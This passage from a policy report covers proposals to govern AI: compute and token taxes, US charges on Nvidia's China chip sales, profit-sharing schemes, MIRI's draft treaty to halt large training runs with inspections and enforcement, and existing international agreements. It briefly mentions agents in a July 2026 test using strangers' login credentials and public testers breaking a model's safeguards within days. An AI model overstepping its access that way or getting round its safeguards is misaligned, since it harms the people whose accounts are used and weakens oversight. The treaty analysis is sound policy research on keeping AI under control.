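Restrepo and ITIF both warn that a US tax would push AI development overseas. ITIF says Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates already attract data centres, and argues that the tax would change where developers work without slowing AI worldwide.

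This leakage depends on the cost of moving. Suppose training abroad costs 20% more because of higher prices, worse connections and the risk of losing access to chips. Developers would then pay a 10% tax but move to avoid a 50% tax. Raising the rate above 20% would have no further effect, so with *T* at eight months, the longest delay a government could obtain is 2.1 months. The US government could raise the cost of moving by restricting exports of the chips that foreign data centres need. It could also tax American cloud companies on the computing they sell through foreign subsidiaries.

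A token tax is harder to escape, because it depends on where the customer is. A user in Greece would pay the Greek tax even if the model ran in Texas, which is why Irwin and colleagues think it would help countries that have no AI developers of their own. The tax would not cover training, but a government could also charge for the compute used to train any model sold in its territory, wherever the developer trained it. Tax officials would need reliable records from foreign data centres, and the charge would still miss models that a developer kept abroad for its own use.

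If many countries adopted the same tax, developers would have less to gain from moving, but powerful governments might resist. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group such as the European Union could withstand such pressure better than a single country.

AI taxes also face opposition inside the United States, where ALEC's *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, calls on Congress to prohibit federal taxes that single out AI. According to Faivre and Cen, however, Congress can pass major tax legislation with a simple majority, whereas a licensing law would usually need a larger majority to overcome a filibuster.

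## Charges on AI chips and claims on AI profits

Congress has not passed a tax on computing or tokens, but since 2025 the US government has sought a share of what Nvidia earns from selling AI chips in China. Other proposals would claim part of the profits from AI instead of charging for chips.

### From 15% of revenue to a 25% tariff

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from shipping the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with US export controls, to China. It later allowed the sales after Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). In August 2025, Nvidia's finance chief said the government had not published a regulation to implement the arrangement (Fortune, 2025).

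Nvidia may never have paid the government its 15% share of H20 chip sales. Its top lawyer, Tim Teter, testified under oath on 2 December 2026 that he had told the administration the company would not pay, because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing". News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026) notes that his testimony does not settle whether Nvidia paid anything. Nvidia sold about $60 million of H20 chips under its licences, so the government's share would have been only $9 million.

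In late 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200, this time for 25%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that Trump had started at 50%, that Huang himself had suggested 15%, and that Trump had then decided on 25%. By his account the rate was negotiated, whereas a Pigouvian tax is set to match the harm that a sale causes to others.

The method also changed on 14 January 2026, when Trump imposed a 25% tariff on the H200 and similar chips, using a 1962 law that lets the president restrict imports for national security reasons. Reuters' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on imports of some AI chips* (2026) notes that the tariff does not apply to chips for US data centres and start-ups. The tariff covers a narrow set of imports "not intended for use in the United States", according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section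 232 tariff*. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but Nvidia's export licences require an inspection in the United States before the chips go to China, so they incur the tariff when they enter the country.

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | 15% of revenue | 25% tariff |
| Method | Informal agreement | Import duty before re-export |
| Known sales | About $60 million | $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, and less than $0.9 billion in the quarter before |
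| Implied charge | $9 million, perhaps never paid | About $600 million for the quarter to October |

The $600 million is an estimate. The government charges the tariff on the chips' declared value at import, which may differ from the sale price, and Nvidia may also have paid it on chips it had not yet sold. The $2.4 billion in sales was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the same quarter.

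China's government limited sales more than the tariff did. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the H200 chips had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August Beijing began admitting limited deliveries case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s, but about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports (Reuters, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

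On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200 chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. A day earlier, the US government had issued rules barring advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang had resigned earlier that month but soon returned as chief executive. He told lawmakers on 1 December that Nvidia would pay 25% on its newer Blackwell chips if the government allowed their sale and asked for the money.

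### Two bans on charging exporters

The US Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The southern states wanted this rule because they feared that a northern majority in Congress would tax their tobacco and rice. The Supreme Court still applies it strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), the Court struck down a tax on insurance for exported goods, even though the tax did not single out exports.

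The government may charge exporters a fee for a service, but in *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998) the Supreme Court ruled that a harbour charge based on cargo value was a tax, because that value did not reflect how much an exporter used the harbour. A charge of 15% of revenue has the same defect, since a licence for $1 billion of chips does not cost the government ten times as much to process as one for $100 million.

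Nvidia's consent would have given the government only a weak argument that the charge wasn't a tax, because the company could not lawfully sell the chips without agreeing to it. A second obstacle is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which bars the Commerce Department from charging a fee for considering a licence application.

On paper, the tariff avoids both bans because it is a charge on imports and the customs service collects it separately from the licence. The Supreme Court also set a helpful precedent in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin* (1976), when it let the president use the same 1962 law to charge licence fees on imported oil.

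But Nvidia brings the chips into the United States only because the export licence requires it, and the tariff exempts chips that stay there. A court that looked at the effect of the rules could decide that they amount to an export tax. It could also question how chips that are only passing through threaten national security as imports. The companies that pay have the clearest right to sue, but they have been reluctant to offend the officials who grant their licences. Teter objected to the 15% charge in private, but Nvidia did not challenge it in court.

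### One charge, two purposes

A charge can restrict sales only if it gives buyers a reason to buy less or sellers a reason to sell less. Nvidia says in its report for the quarter to July 2026 that it has been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its Chinese customers, so the tariff gave them no reason to buy fewer chips. Nvidia still had good reason to sell, because its production costs average only about a quarter of its revenue. If an H200 sells for $25,000 and has the same margin, Nvidia keeps $12,500 after paying $6,250 in production costs and $6,250 for the 25% tariff. The sale would remain profitable until the tariff reached about 75%.

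A high enough rate would restrict sales but raise little money, so a government that wants the money has to approve the sales. If Chinese companies had taken delivery of all 580,000 approved chips at $25,000 each, the tariff would have raised about $3.6 billion. Officials who later decided the chips were too dangerous to sell would have had to give up that income.

Critics think the conflict has already affected policy. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, said of the 15% deal, "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips." After Huang's testimony, Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the administration had put national security "up for sale". The committee also found that the approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Both would have faced the same 25% charge as any other customer.

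Huang argues that American companies should compete in China, a market he puts at about $100 billion a year. If officials had first decided that a sale was safe, taking a share of it would do no further harm to security. In Huang's account, however, the president negotiated that share as part of giving permission. The money probably did little to tempt the Treasury, since $3.6 billion is less than 0.1% of federal revenue. It may have mattered more as a visible success for the president.

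Kevin O'Neil of the Rockefeller Foundation, a charity, wrote that the 15% charge shows how a tax on AI's inputs could work (O'Neil, *Taxing AI to serve public good*, 2025). The tariff that replaced it shows that customs officers can tax advanced chips at the border. But it exempts the American data centres where the leading developers train their models, so it does nothing to restrain those developers.

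### Taxes on excess profits

An excess-profits tax lets a company earn a normal return on its investment and takes a large share of anything above that. Suppose a company has invested $100 billion and the government considers 10% a normal return. If the company earns $50 billion in a year, $40 billion is excess, and a 50% tax takes $20 billion. In 2024, International Monetary Fund staff advised governments against special taxes on AI but suggested stronger taxes on capital income, possibly including one on excess profits.

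Like other taxes on profit, this one should do little to change which models companies build, but only if the government also shares in their losses. For example, a model that costs $10 billion and has a 20% chance of earning $60 billion would gain its developer $2 billion on average. If the government takes half of the profit but none of the losses, the developer keeps $25 billion when the model succeeds and loses $10 billion when it fails, for an average loss of $3 billion. If the government also covers half of any loss, the developer gains $1 billion on average, and the project is still worthwhile.

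Google can reduce its tax bill by deducting the cost of a failed model from its advertising profits, but a start-up with no other profits can't. An excess-profits tax could therefore discourage new developers from taking risks without changing the largest companies' plans.

A temporary tax could even speed up development. The United States taxed excess profits at up to 95% during the Second World War. At that rate, a developer that could deduct $1 billion of chips immediately would bear only $50 million of the cost, so it would want to buy them before the tax ended.

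A tax on AI profits would not require officials to count chips or tokens, because they already audit profits. But a developer can assign its models to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and report the profits there. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to a minimum corporate tax of 15% to limit this practice, but in January 2026 the United States obtained an exemption for its companies from the main parts of the scheme. A tax on profits would also collect nothing from OpenAI and Anthropic until they become profitable.

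### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed a voluntary alternative in *The Windfall Clause*. Long before becoming extremely profitable, a developer would sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits that were large compared with the world economy. The money would go to causes that benefit humanity broadly. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets. The dollar amounts below assume a world economy of $120 trillion a year.

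| Annual profit as a share of the world economy | In dollars | Share given away within the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1–10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A developer with a profit of $2 trillion would give away 1% of $1.08 trillion and 20% of $800 billion, for a total of $170.8 billion, or 8.5% of its profit.

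The lowest threshold no longer looks remote. Nvidia made a profit of $118 billion in the first half of its current financial year. At that rate, its annual profit would be $236 billion, and it would owe about $1.2 billion, or 0.5% of that profit, if it had signed the clause. However, O'Keefe and colleagues had AI developers in mind, not chipmakers like Nvidia.

They argue that a company should find the promise cheap to make, because it will probably never earn enough to pay much. In return, it gains goodwill from the public, its staff and governments. American law gives directors wide freedom to make donations, so shareholders would struggle to stop them from signing. The recipients could enforce the promise in court as a contract.

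However, by the time the promise became expensive, the company would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It could move profits to an affiliate that had not signed, or press the recipients to accept less. OpenAI's history shows that a company can drop a limit on investors' profits. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. In October 2025, when the company was worth about $500 billion, it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26%. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated safeguards but did not stop the change.

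O'Keefe and colleagues hope that sharing the gains would make companies and countries less desperate to win a race to develop AI. The schedule is too mild to have much of this effect early on, since a developer with a profit of $1 trillion would keep more than 99% of it. The promise would also provide nothing for the victims of an accident at a company that had not yet made enormous profits. A government might even feel less need to restrain a developer that had promised to share its wealth.

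### Public funds and government shareholdings

A government can also claim a share of future profits by owning part of the AI companies. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman suggested that large American companies should transfer shares worth 2.5% of their market value to a public fund every year. A company worth $1 trillion would hand over $25 billion of shares in the first year. After ten years the public would own about 22% of the company if the fund kept all its shares. Tax officials could enforce this easily for listed companies, because the stock market sets their value every day, but they would have to estimate the value of private ones.

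OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026, in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The paper proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. It left governments and AI companies to decide where the fund's first money would come from.

President Trump is considering a more direct method, which is for the government to take a stake in Nvidia. According to Cameron, he told the New York Post in December 2026 that he had thought about the idea, and White House officials regarded it as serious, although he had not yet raised it with the company. The government made a similar deal in August 2025, when it took about 10% of Intel, a struggling American chip maker, in exchange for grants it had promised but not yet paid. Nvidia doesn't need such help, so the government would have to buy the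 shares or demand them in return for something else. Demanding them in return for export licences would raise the same legal objections as the 15% charge.

A shareholding gives the government a financial reason not to restrain the company. A 10% stake would have entitled it to about $6 billion of Nvidia's profit for the quarter to July 2026. A strict limit on training compute would reduce demand for chips, and the stake would lose value on the day the government announced the limit. Taxes already give governments a similar interest, since Nvidia set aside about $12 billion for income taxes in the same quarter. But a falling share price is much more visible than a gradual loss of tax revenue.

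Paying the returns directly to citizens could make limits on AI development more unpopular. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly oil dividend since 1982, and politicians who reduce it risk losing votes. People who received a yearly cheque from AI companies might similarly oppose a pause in development. Norway limits its dependence on oil by investing its oil money abroad in thousands of companies across many industries. A public AI fund could diversify in the same way, so that a limit on frontier training would cost it little.

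A share can also give a government control without a claim on profits. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government received a "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in a frontier developer could give the government a veto over large training runs and internal deployment without giving it a reason to want higher profits. But unless the terms set out when the government could use the veto, developers would face the same uncertainty that Anthropic faced in June 2026.

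## A draft treaty to halt the largest training runs

A licence, a tax or a golden share binds only the developers within one government's reach. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop the most advanced AI development everywhere. In November 2025 its governance team published a full draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 explains the 15 articles in plainer language. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign the treaty.

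The draft treaty is meant to postpone superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. For legal purposes, it defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a model, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised run above its limits is intended to produce one.

### The case for a halt

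MIRI believes that catastrophe is the most likely result of building superintelligence with current methods, because nobody knows how to reliably give a model particular goals. Many people think this overstates the risk, but Scher and colleagues argue that even much lower odds would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They add that nuclear regulators demand strict precautions against far smaller risks.

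The survey records opinions about an unprecedented event, so it is weak evidence for any particular number. The comparison with nuclear safety also requires an estimate of how much a halt would reduce the danger, and Scher and colleagues give none. They do acknowledge that a halt would have drawbacks, including that some useful AI would not be built and the United States would lose its lead.

Some critics would prefer a short pause in which AI systems did most of the safety research. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems might be unable to solve the problem, and that systems that could solve it might already be too dangerous to trust.

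### What the draft bans and who decides

Article IV limits training compute. The limits are stricter for further training of an existing model, because that model may already be very capable.

| Compute used | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
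| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Banned |

The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for stricter duties, and less than a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024. Companies could keep running their existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other states. The council would decide by consensus, so each member could veto any decision. A technical body under the council would run the inspections and update the rules. Its director-general could change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

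*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a separate version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would share power more widely, through a 15-seat council that would take most decisions by majority vote. Five of the seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

### One data centre under the agreement

The draft treaty covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A data centre that runs a chatbot on 2,000 H100s would be far above that threshold.

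Article V would give the United States 120 days to register the data centre. The register would list the centre's location, the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and how they are connected, with an update every 90 days. The company would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials had overseen their destruction. The company would keep ownership, and the chips could stay in Ohio if inspectors could secure the building. Otherwise the chips would go to another site, and the company would use them remotely.

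Inside the building, the company would have to accept inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and meters on its power, heat and network traffic. It would also have to declare what the chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the jobs to check. If the inspectors could not rule out forbidden training, the company would have to switch the chips off.

Under Scher and colleagues' fairly optimistic efficiency assumptions, 2,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10^18 useful operations per second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in 83 minutes, 10^23 in 14 hours and 10^24 in just under six days. The company could therefore retrain its chatbot for up to 83 minutes without asking permission.

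A developer that wanted to train for seven hours would first have to submit its code, training data and an estimate of the compute, and could use only techniques on an approved list. One American and one Chinese inspector, both at the site, would have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could then request copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if the model's abilities looked worrying. The draft allows exemptions for specialised uses, so a medical model might get easier treatment.

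Either inspector could refuse, so Chinese and American officials could block products from each other's countries. Inspectors would not be allowed to take away data or storage devices, but they would still see code that companies now guard closely.

### Finding hidden chips

The Ohio company would find it hard to hide 2,000 chips from its own government, which can demand sales records, question technicians and search buildings. China would worry more that the US government was helping to hide them. So each side would also use its own satellites and spies, and the draft forbids interfering with the satellites.

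Larger clusters are easier to find. Satellites can spot sites with about 10,000 chips, but Scher and colleagues are unsure whether they can spot sites with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be hard to detect. Their appendix therefore gives authorities one day to find the largest sites, ten days for those above 1,000 chips and two years for the smallest, although Article V allows only 120 days for all of them.

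Smuggled chips would not appear in sales records, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A cheating state could also spread its chips across a hundred hidden clusters of 16 each. Together these could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if software could link them as efficiently as chips in one building. The draft would therefore ban research into training across many sites.

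Whistleblowers may be the best source of information about small sites. A secret project needs technicians and suppliers as well as researchers, and some of them may fear superintelligence. The draft would void any secrecy contract that stopped someone from reporting a violation, and it would require members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

A state that suspected another of breaking the treaty could request a "challenge inspection", with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could veto one on its own territory. A veto would at least be a warning sign of a possible violation. Under the 15-seat version of the council, a majority could order the inspection, but neither country is likely to sign a treaty that lets others outvote it on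 inspections.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to determine whether the chips are being used for permitted work or forbidden training. Some methods for doing this exist, but the most convenient ones do not yet.

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras | Nuclear inspectors already use them |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Work for large sites |
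| Slow connections between chips, which allow a model to run but hinder training | Feasible with the algorithms of 2025 |
| Rerunning declared jobs | Needs development |
| Location tracking through software updates | Owners could refuse the update, and a state could probably defeat it |
| Tamper-resistant controls inside chips | Two to five years for strong versions, then more time to fit them |
| Detecting dangerous uses of an existing model | Uncertain |

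The last row has become more important since August 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that monitoring training was enough because existing models could not obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer. By late 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading developers. *The Closing Window* (2026), which studies a regime based on the draft, concludes that once catastrophically dangerous models exist, inspectors must also monitor how people run them. They could look for forbidden work, such as AI research, or check that chips ran only approved models. Both are more intrusive than watching for large training runs. Inspectors in Ohio, for example, might need to know what customers were asking the chatbot to do.

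### Restricting research

Limits on compute would not stop progress by themselves, because algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and training below that level is unrestricted. A December 2025 analysis by MIRI suggests that the compute needed to match an existing model may fall 60-fold each year, which would shorten the time to less than 14 months. The technical body could lower the limits to keep up, but eventually it would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider perhaps impossible and certainly undesirable.

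Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or robots for particular tasks, would remain legal.

Scher and colleagues answer the criticism that nobody can enforce a ban on ideas by arguing that few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview such people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Most researchers obey the law, so a ban on funding and publication would probably stop much of the work.

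Scher and colleagues admit that a small group with a new idea and ordinary computers would be much harder to find. Interviews also wouldn't reveal research done by AI agents, which is another reason to monitor how people run existing models. The ban's scope is also unsettled. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a paper about enforcing the ban, takes no position on which research it should cover.

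The objection that such a ban is illiberal is harder to answer. A foreign official questioning an American scientist about unpublished ideas would alarm many people who accept limits on chips. Scher and colleagues point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case.

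They concede that a government could abuse powers to track chips and researchers, but argue that superintelligence would be worse for freedom, since it might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That argument is serious if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the surveillance would come long before any benefit.

### States that refuse to join

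Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. The draft therefore puts pressure on states that don't join by normally barring members from selling them AI chips or the machines that make them. Those states could still rent computing power in member states, where inspectors would monitor its use.

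If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, Article XII allows "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended. It could not take territory or overthrow the government. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, has compared the coalition to defensive alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat.

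Such strikes could start a war. Scher and colleagues answer that governments that feared superintelligence might attack even without a treaty, and that written rules would deter the target and make abuse less likely. But only members would promise not to retaliate, and a strike on a nuclear power could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. The threat is therefore credible mainly against weaker countries. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but those attacks also interrupted inspections there.

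### The 2023 forerunner

Miotti and Wasil (2023) had already proposed a ban at 10^24 FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Their draft is much shorter and leaves most of the enforcement to later negotiations.

| | 2023 draft | MIRI's 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new training | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Existing models above the limit | Nobody may possess or use them | Companies may keep running them |
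| Regulation or monitoring starts at | 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Chips | States report large concentrations | States register every cluster above 16 H100s and allow inspectors in |
| Better algorithms | Yearly meetings review the limits | Ban on some research, plus adjustable limits |
| Enforcement | Members negotiate an agency later | US–Chinese council and technical body |
| Leaving | Six months' notice | Twelve months' notice and surrender or disabling of AI chips |

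The older draft is stricter in one respect, because its ban on use would have covered GPT-4, which was already on sale. It would also have taken effect once any two states had ratified it. MIRI's version would not control existing models, but it includes much more detail on how each side would detect cheating by the other.

### Why a state might cheat

Two states can both gain from a pause and still be tempted to break it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) illustrates this with the payoffs below. Each cell gives state A's payoff, then state B's.

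| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

In this example, survival is worth 1 to each of the two states, and control of advanced AI is worth another 4. A state that advances alone gets all 4; otherwise each state gets 2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A state's expected payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, and 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 if it advances alone.

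A and B each do better by advancing, whatever the other does. Without verification, both advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 from a joint pause.

Suppose the other side has a chance *q* of catching a cheat in time. It then resumes its own development, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The expected result of cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*q*, which is less than 2.5 if *q* is above about 32%. If sanctions take another 1.0 from a cheat who is caught, this threshold falls to about 22%.

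On these figures, inspectors could deter cheating without catching every cheat. But at a detection rate of 32%, a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, and one success could kill everyone. Gan also stresses that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control.

Cheating must be detected before the cheater overtakes the country that paused. In Gan's model, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. So after one year of the pause, a secret project would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7 months.

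If inspectors discover a secret project at an average rate of *m* per month, and it needs *w* months to catch up, their chance of finding it in time is

*q* = 1 − e^(−*mw*)

At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of detection requires a rate of one discovery every 31 months. Two years later, it requires one every 15 months, which costs about twice as much. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either state after about 19 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends the pause to about 32 months. If both countries commit to the same level of safety research, the pause becomes more valuable and lasts about 25 months. Article VI of MIRI's draft offers another remedy, which is to let the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

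The temptation to cheat also depends on how dangerous governments think their own projects are. With Gan's other values unchanged, a state that thought advancing alone carried more than a 34% chance of catastrophe would get less than 2.5 even if nobody caught it. Scher and colleagues expect a race to leave everyone worse off and call the incentive to cheat "illusory". But a government that signs because it fears a rival's project might still think its own is safe enough to justify cheating.

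Great fear of a race creates a different problem. If a renewed race had an 80% chance of catastrophe, as in the scenario behind Gan's model, the state that discovered the cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to resume development would deter nobody until safety research had made a race less dangerous. Until then, the treaty would depend on sanctions and force, which may be why MIRI's draft covers them at such length.

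### When the limits should end

MIRI's draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once researchers have had several years' success in solving alignment problems (problems in making AI pursue the goals people intend) and agree that their methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single development project under international monitoring. Either the United States or China could veto a change, so one country alone could keep the limits in place after the danger had passed.

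Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for guidance in earlier arms-control and environmental agreements. None included a test for whether its purpose had been achieved, and they relied instead on time limits and rights to withdraw.

| Agreement | Duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years, with two years' notice to end it | Japan gave notice in the 1930s |
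| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | No end date, withdrawal possible after four years | Nobody has withdrawn |
| START nuclear treaty, 1991 | 15 years, renewable for five | Later treaties replaced it |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, extended by five | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has expired |

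Finke's main model is the Vienna Convention, which committed its members to research the ozone problem before they knew which limits they needed. The binding Montreal Protocol followed two years later. Finke would reverse this order for AI. Governments would limit training at once, and a new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

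The conditions for relaxing the treaty's limits would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Writing them would be difficult, as one of Finke's examples shows. Testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, but none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the challenge opened to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

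The five-year deadline would stop one country from preserving the limits indefinitely, but a country that wanted to end them could reject every proposal and wait for the deadline. Finke's term is much longer than the 19 months in Gan's example, so the agreement would need cheap monitoring or limits on new chips to last that long.

The two plans differ most on withdrawal. Finke recommends four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. MIRI's draft requires 12 months, during which the departing state must hand over its AI chips or disable them. Finke's rule would make joining less risky for a government that doubts its rivals. But a state that left with 10,000 H100s still running could complete a forbidden training run in little more than a day.

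## What governments have agreed with each other so far

Governments' agreements on AI mainly cover human rights, regular talks and information sharing. One is a treaty that has not yet taken effect, and the others are not legally binding. None of them limits how capable an AI model may be or how much compute a developer may use to train it.

### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. The EU and 11 non-member countries, including the United States and Japan, took part in the negotiations (BABL AI, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). The Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule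 of law.

A country that joins must assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to these three things, and give people a remedy when a system violates their rights. It must also consider whether to ban some uses. It has to report on its measures to a conference of the members within two years, and regularly after that. The treaty creates no inspectors, and no court that could penalise a country for doing too little.

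The Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the next four ratifications must come from members. No EU country has signed separately, so the most likely candidates are other signatories such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The treaty would start on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so a fifth ratification on 10 January 2027 would bring it into force on 1 May. The United States signed in 2024 under President Biden but has not ratified it, and China has not signed.

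The treaty has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty might therefore cover a test like OpenAI's in July 2026, in which agents used strangers' login credentials, but a government might realise this only after the test had gone wrong.

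Each country also decides whether to apply the treaty's rules to private companies directly, as Norway has promised to do, or to take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has promised. The EU will rely on its AI Act, and its declaration mentions companies that sell, supply or use AI systems but not companies that only develop them. The treaty therefore adds little to the restraints that frontier developers already face in Europe.

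### The talks between the United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The two governments' accounts of what they agreed sometimes differ. After the May meeting, a White House fact sheet announced shared positions on Iranian and North Korean nuclear weapons that Chinese statements did not affirm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. An AI agreement is more credible if both governments have published it, which they have done only for the September results.

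| Reported result | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Both governments' written statements, September |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written statements, September |
| Coordination to keep AI under human control | China's written account of what Xi said, November |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Press reports of the November meeting |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | A US official's television interview, November |

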